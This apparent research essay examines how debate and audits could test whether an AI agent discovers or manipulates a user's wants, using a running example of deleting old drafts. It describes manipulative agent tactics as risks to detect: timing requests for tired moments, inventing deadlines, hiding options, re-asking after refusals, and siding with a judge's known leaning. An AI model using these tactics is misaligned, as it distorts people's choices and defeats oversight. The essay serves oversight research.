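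The main advantage of this approach is that developers have to write down the baseline and budget they choose, so other people can see the choice and object to it. Training a model on thumbs-up ratings also involves choosing which of a person's wants will count, usually the ones she has just after the model talks to her, but the developer may never notice making this choice. Kanwal and Tran suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence. On the evidence so far, an AI companion that someone confides in every day should probably face much stricter limits than a chatbot that occasionally mentions a basic income.

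## Can oversight check an answer about wants without an answer key?

Limiting how far an AI changes what people want requires being able to tell whether it found out what a person wanted or persuaded her to want it. Oversight researchers have good tests of whether a judge reaches the right answer, but these tests depend on someone knowing that answer in advance.

### How experimenters score a debate

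Most experiments withhold information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), two debaters with access to a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story and, because it was fiction, could hardly guess the answer from general knowledge. The experimenters knew the answer, so they could count how often the judge chose correctly. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also withheld the text from its judges.

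*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) explains why researchers start with such artificial cases. Debate is meant for questions that nobody can answer independently, but then nobody can check whether the debate reached the right answer. Researchers therefore start with questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, and work up to harder ones.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about obscure facts instead of a hidden text. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. People chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which isn't a significant change.

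Carro and colleagues considered using subjective questions but left them for a separate study. They point out that a debate might change people's minds about such questions without showing that anyone was judging better. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer could argue that a research agent trained through debate is safe. It also limits the agent to conceptual and empirical questions, leaving out any that involve value judgements.

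### When the judge is also the subject

The original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), used an example that mixes facts with wants. The judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can answer that a faster passport service exists. An experimenter could check both passport claims with the passport office.

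*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* has another version of the debate, in which one side says that Bali is too hot and the other replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Only the judge can confirm that she has this preference. The second debater benefits if the judge comes to believe she has it, even if she didn't when the debate began.

In an ordinary debate experiment, the judge answers a question about a story, and no argument can change the story. When Mara judges a debate about whether she wants her old drafts, the question is about her, so a good enough argument can change what she wants along with her verdict.

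Suppose an AI predicts that 100 people will want to delete their old drafts, then persuades them all that they should. If the experimenter checks the prediction against what they say afterwards, the AI scores 100%. It could also have scored 100% by predicting that they would all want to keep the drafts and arguing equally well for that. The same people can't have already wanted both, so a perfect score doesn't show that the AI discovered what they wanted.

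*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the ideal judge of a debate as someone with neutral prior beliefs who doesn't know which side the untrusted model favours. This makes sense for factual questions, because a judge who already believes one answer may scrutinise arguments for it less. But when the question is what Mara wants, the debate is supposed to find her existing leanings, and if she were neutral about the drafts, she would have none to find.

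The rule for ending a debate also works less well for questions about wants. In the 2018 proposal, a debate stops when one side doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. In the passport case, this will often happen because the relevant facts have run out, but when the question is what Mara wants, it may only mean that one debater has run out of ways to influence her.

Researchers also cannot measure how far Mara defers to the AI. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity*, people who saw an AI's judgement, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided people on the examples the AI had got wrong. The researchers could detect this because they knew which examples those were. If Mara accepts a confident but mistaken account of what she wants, nobody has a list of the AI's mistakes to check it against.

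### Five possible answer keys

An experimenter could still score the AI against something Mara says. The difficulty is deciding which of her answers to use.

| Answer key | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer before the debate | A view that the debate couldn't have influenced | Anything the debate helps her remember or learn, and whether she had a view at all |
| Her verdict straight afterwards | What she now says she wants | Whether the debate found that want or created it |
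| Her verdict some weeks later | What outlasts the mood and pressure of the debate | Lasting influence, and changes that have nothing to do with the debate |
| Her verdict after deliberation | What she thinks after hearing both sides and taking her time | The influence of whoever chose how she would deliberate |
| The answer she gives in every wording | Whether her answer survives a change of phrasing | What to do when her answers differ, and persuasion that works in every wording |

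The debate can't affect her earlier answer, which is a great advantage in an answer key. But if Mara first says "delete," and a debater then reminds her of the dispute with the client, she may sensibly decide to keep the drafts. Scoring her against her first answer would treat that good advice as making her less accurate. This key would also give the AI credit for matching a non-attitude, since the record doesn't show whether she had thought about the drafts before someone asked.

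Using several keys together helps somewhat. If Mara says "keep" before the debate, "delete" straight after it and "keep" again a month later, the debate probably put pressure on her that wore off. If she says "keep" beforehand and "delete" both times afterwards, she may have learned something or the AI may have permanently influenced her, and the agent can't tell which from the keys. If she says "delete" every time and in every wording, the agent can be fairly confident, but it could have found out by asking her, without any debate.

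### How accurate could a prediction be?

Even a perfect answer key wouldn't let an AI predict Mara's answers perfectly if her answers vary. Suppose she answers a set of yes-or-no questions twice and repeats her answer 80% of the time. Let p be the chance that she gives her more frequent answer on any one occasion. She repeats herself if she gives that answer both times or the other answer both times, so

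p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8

p = (1 + √0.6) / 2 ≈ 0.89

An AI that always predicts her more frequent answer will be right about 89% of the time. No predictor can do better on average, however much information it has about her.

This assumes all the questions are equally unstable and her answers on the two occasions are independent. Suppose instead she always gives the same answer to 60% of the questions and tosses a coin for the other 40%. She still repeats herself 80% of the time, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. But the best predictor is right only 80% of the time, because it can't beat chance on the coin tosses. With a repeat rate of 80%, the ceiling can be anywhere from 80% to 89%, depending on how the instability is spread over the questions.

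Asking the same questions many times, rather than just twice, would show where in this range it lies. That is a good reason to use ten sessions, as Boerstler and colleagues did for their kidney cases. Even then, if Mara remembers her earlier answers and repeats them to seem consistent, she will look steadier than she is.

Researchers often treat the repeat rate as the human benchmark. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a collection of survey answers for building simulated people, participants matched their own earlier answers with an average accuracy of 81.7%. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the simulations reached 71.7%, or about 87.7% of that benchmark. A predictor can score above 100% of such a benchmark. For example, on yes-or-no questions that are all equally unstable, with a repeat rate of 80%, a perfect predictor would score 111%.

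A model can beat the typical person in the same way when it predicts a group's verdict. For *TASTE* (2026), panels of five designers compared pairs of AI-generated designs. A randomly chosen designer would agree with the majority of the other four about 74% of the time. A model can do better by always choosing the likely majority answer, even where a typical designer would waver. *TASTE* warns that a score above 78% on these data probably means that test answers have leaked into training or something is wrong with the answer key.

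A score above the ceiling would be a similar warning about an agent that predicts Mara's answers. The agent might have learned what makes her answers vary, such as that she says "delete" when she is tired. But it might also be choosing when and how to ask. An agent that asks for permission to delete things only late in the evening could predict her answer correctly nearly every time. A lower score doesn't rule out influence, because an agent can influence her answers and still predict them badly.

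Some of the gap between predictions and people's answers comes from model error. Park and colleagues estimated how much by correcting for instability in both people's and simulations' answers. On survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation between them rose from 0.64 to 0.74, still well short of 1. This correction requires repeated answers to the same questions. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017), a study of recommendation systems, reports that very good systems are hard to tell apart near the accuracy ceiling because users' inconsistency can change which one appears best.

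Few researchers collect the repeated answers they would need. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported whether the same person gave the same answer when asked again. One specialist interviewed for the paper called such checks "low-hanging fruit." Another noted that people's understanding of what they are rating changes as they work.

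### Telling discovery from influence

An experiment on disputed facts comes close to what a test for wants would need. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether a claim was true, then either questioned two AI debaters or consulted a single AI adviser arguing for a randomly chosen answer, and judged again. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser changed little, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

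Because Rahman and colleagues recorded the first verdicts, their figures also show how often people ended up on the single adviser's side:

| What the adviser argued for | Sessions | Judge ended on the adviser's side |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's first verdict, which was right | 135 | 90% |
| The judge's first verdict, which was wrong | 90 | 81% |
| The opposite verdict, which was right | 83 | 75% |
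| The opposite verdict, which was wrong | 140 | 51% |

When the adviser opposed a judge's first verdict, the judge switched 75% of the time if the adviser was right and 51% if it was wrong. That gap suggests judges were partly responding to the truth, although those who started with the right answer may also have switched less because they knew more. It's still worrying that wrong advisers talked judges out of a correct answer about half the time.

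Without an answer key, an experimenter would have to merge the last two rows and would see only that people switched 60% of the time. Anyone running the same experiment on wants would also lack an answer key, so they could see that the adviser changed many verdicts, but not whether it had helped or misled those people.

A better experiment would start with people who have a real decision to make, such as what to do with their own old files. Before anyone talks to the AI, the researchers would ask each person what they want, using more than one wording, and record the answers. They would then randomly assign some people to hear the AI argue for keeping the files and others to hear the same AI argue for deleting them. A third group would answer the question again without hearing either argument, to show how much answers change on their own.

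Suppose 60% of each group says "keep" at the start. The results might look like either of these:

| Group | "Keep" afterwards, if the AI helps people discover their wants | "Keep" afterwards, if the AI's side decides |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 60% | 60% |
| AI argues for keeping | 70% | 80% |
| AI argues for deleting | 70% | 40% |

If verdicts stayed at 60% in every group, the arguments would have made little difference overall. But people can discover what they want without their verdicts matching the record. Thinking seriously about old files might remind them why they kept them, whichever side they heard, and both groups would then move in the same direction. Influence would produce a gap between the two groups, because only chance determined which side each person heard.

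Part of that gap could still come from people having different information. An AI arguing for deletion has no reason to mention a client dispute, so the people it talks to may decide without knowing a relevant fact. The researchers could control for this by giving everyone the same plain list of facts before the final verdict. It would be harder to defend any remaining gap as the result of learning.

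They could also compare people whose recorded answers stayed the same across all wordings with people whose answers changed. If the side the AI took barely affected the first group but largely decided the second group's verdicts, the conversation would be revealing wants in the first group and creating them in the second. Rahman and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern with facts. The single adviser led 41% of judges to abandon a correct answer they had given with low confidence, compared with 27% when their confidence was high.

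Another check is whether a new want shows up in choices the AI never mentioned. If a debate made Mara realise that she cares about future disputes, she should also want to keep the client's emails. Carro and colleagues tried something similar with facts, by asking some people about a related claim that hadn't come up in the debate. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change wasn't statistically significant. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a comparable test with 300 Americans, some of whom answered moral dilemmas without any contact with a language model. Everyone then rated policy proposals, to test whether changes in moral views carried over. Finding the new want in other choices wouldn't prove that the person had discovered something she already cared about, because persuasion can also have wide effects.

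### A debate with no right answer

The closest thing so far to a debate experiment on wants is an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). Four AI models debated 145 subjective questions, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas, but some were broad questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Because there were no right answers to count, the researchers measured which debaters won and how stable the verdicts were.

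The judge usually took the same side of a question when the researchers repeated the debate with different debaters. Its self-agreement was 84.5% when both sides presented their arguments at the same time, 85.9% when they took turns, and 77.7% when a single AI argued for one side. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs largely decided its verdicts. If so, the debates mostly revealed an existing leaning, but the researchers couldn't check this because they hadn't recorded the judge's leanings beforehand. People may also be easier or harder to persuade than this judge, which was a fairly weak model even at the time.

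When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often in nearly every pairing. Speaking order could therefore affect Mara's verdict even if both debaters were honest. Swapping the order for half the participants would reveal any such effect.

The experiment on wants needs to assign sides at random so that the agent can't choose its own. When the models could choose a side, they often picked the one the judge seemed likely to favour, based on a description of the judge, even though this went against their own earlier answers. An agent that did this with Mara would agree with her recorded wants most of the time, so it would seem to have discovered them even if it could have persuaded her of the opposite just as easily.

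The models were also more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand, so using the same AI for both sides doesn't guarantee equally good arguments. If the AI leans towards deleting old files, it may argue for deletion more effectively, and the results could look as though people had wanted that all along. The researchers would need to measure the AI's leaning first and use several models that lean in different directions.

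Even a well-randomised experiment gives only averages. If the side an AI took changed the verdicts of 40% of people like Mara, the researchers would have good reason to distrust her verdict as evidence of what she wanted earlier, but they wouldn't know whether she was one of the 40%.

### Checking what the AI did

Reviewers can find out how the agent treated Mara without knowing what she wanted. If it deleted the drafts, they can check its log to see whether it asked her first, what it asked and how she replied. They can also see whether this was a single clear question or the twentieth request in a row, which matters because people approve most requests without much thought.

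An auditor can compare the options the agent offered the overseer with the options it had. If the agent could have archived the drafts but offered only "keep" and "delete," it left out a relevant option, whatever the overseer would have chosen. The auditor can also check whether the agent told her that some files were the only copies. Debate helps because one AI can point out an option that the other concealed, and the auditor can confirm that the option existed.

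Pressure is harder to define, but parts of it are easy to check. An auditor can count how often the agent asked again after Mara said no, and see whether it invented a deadline or exaggerated the cost of keeping the files. A developer could test for a leading question by randomly assigning people to see either the agent's wording or a plainer one. A large difference between the two groups' answers would show that the wording affected them, and that the agent should have asked in more than one way.

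The auditor can test whether an action is reversible by trying to reverse it. They can restore the archived drafts to see whether they open, and check how long the agent will keep them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends a similar fallback when people disagree about what is right, in which the AI chooses something reasonable on either view or delays while people deliberate further. Decisions about old drafts can usually wait, but the paper notes that some decisions can't, as when a car's brakes fail and the driver must swerve one way or the other.

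Developers can have an answer key for all these checks. They can build a test folder in which archiving is possible and some files have no backup, then count how often the agent mentions both facts before it acts. But they can't score whether a real overseer ends up with the folder she wanted, so an agent could pass every check and still leave Mara with a folder she dislikes.

The checks also depend on what Mara has authorised. She may tell the agent to delete temporary files without asking, because she finds constant questions more annoying than an occasional mistake. An auditor would then check whether the agent deleted only temporary files.
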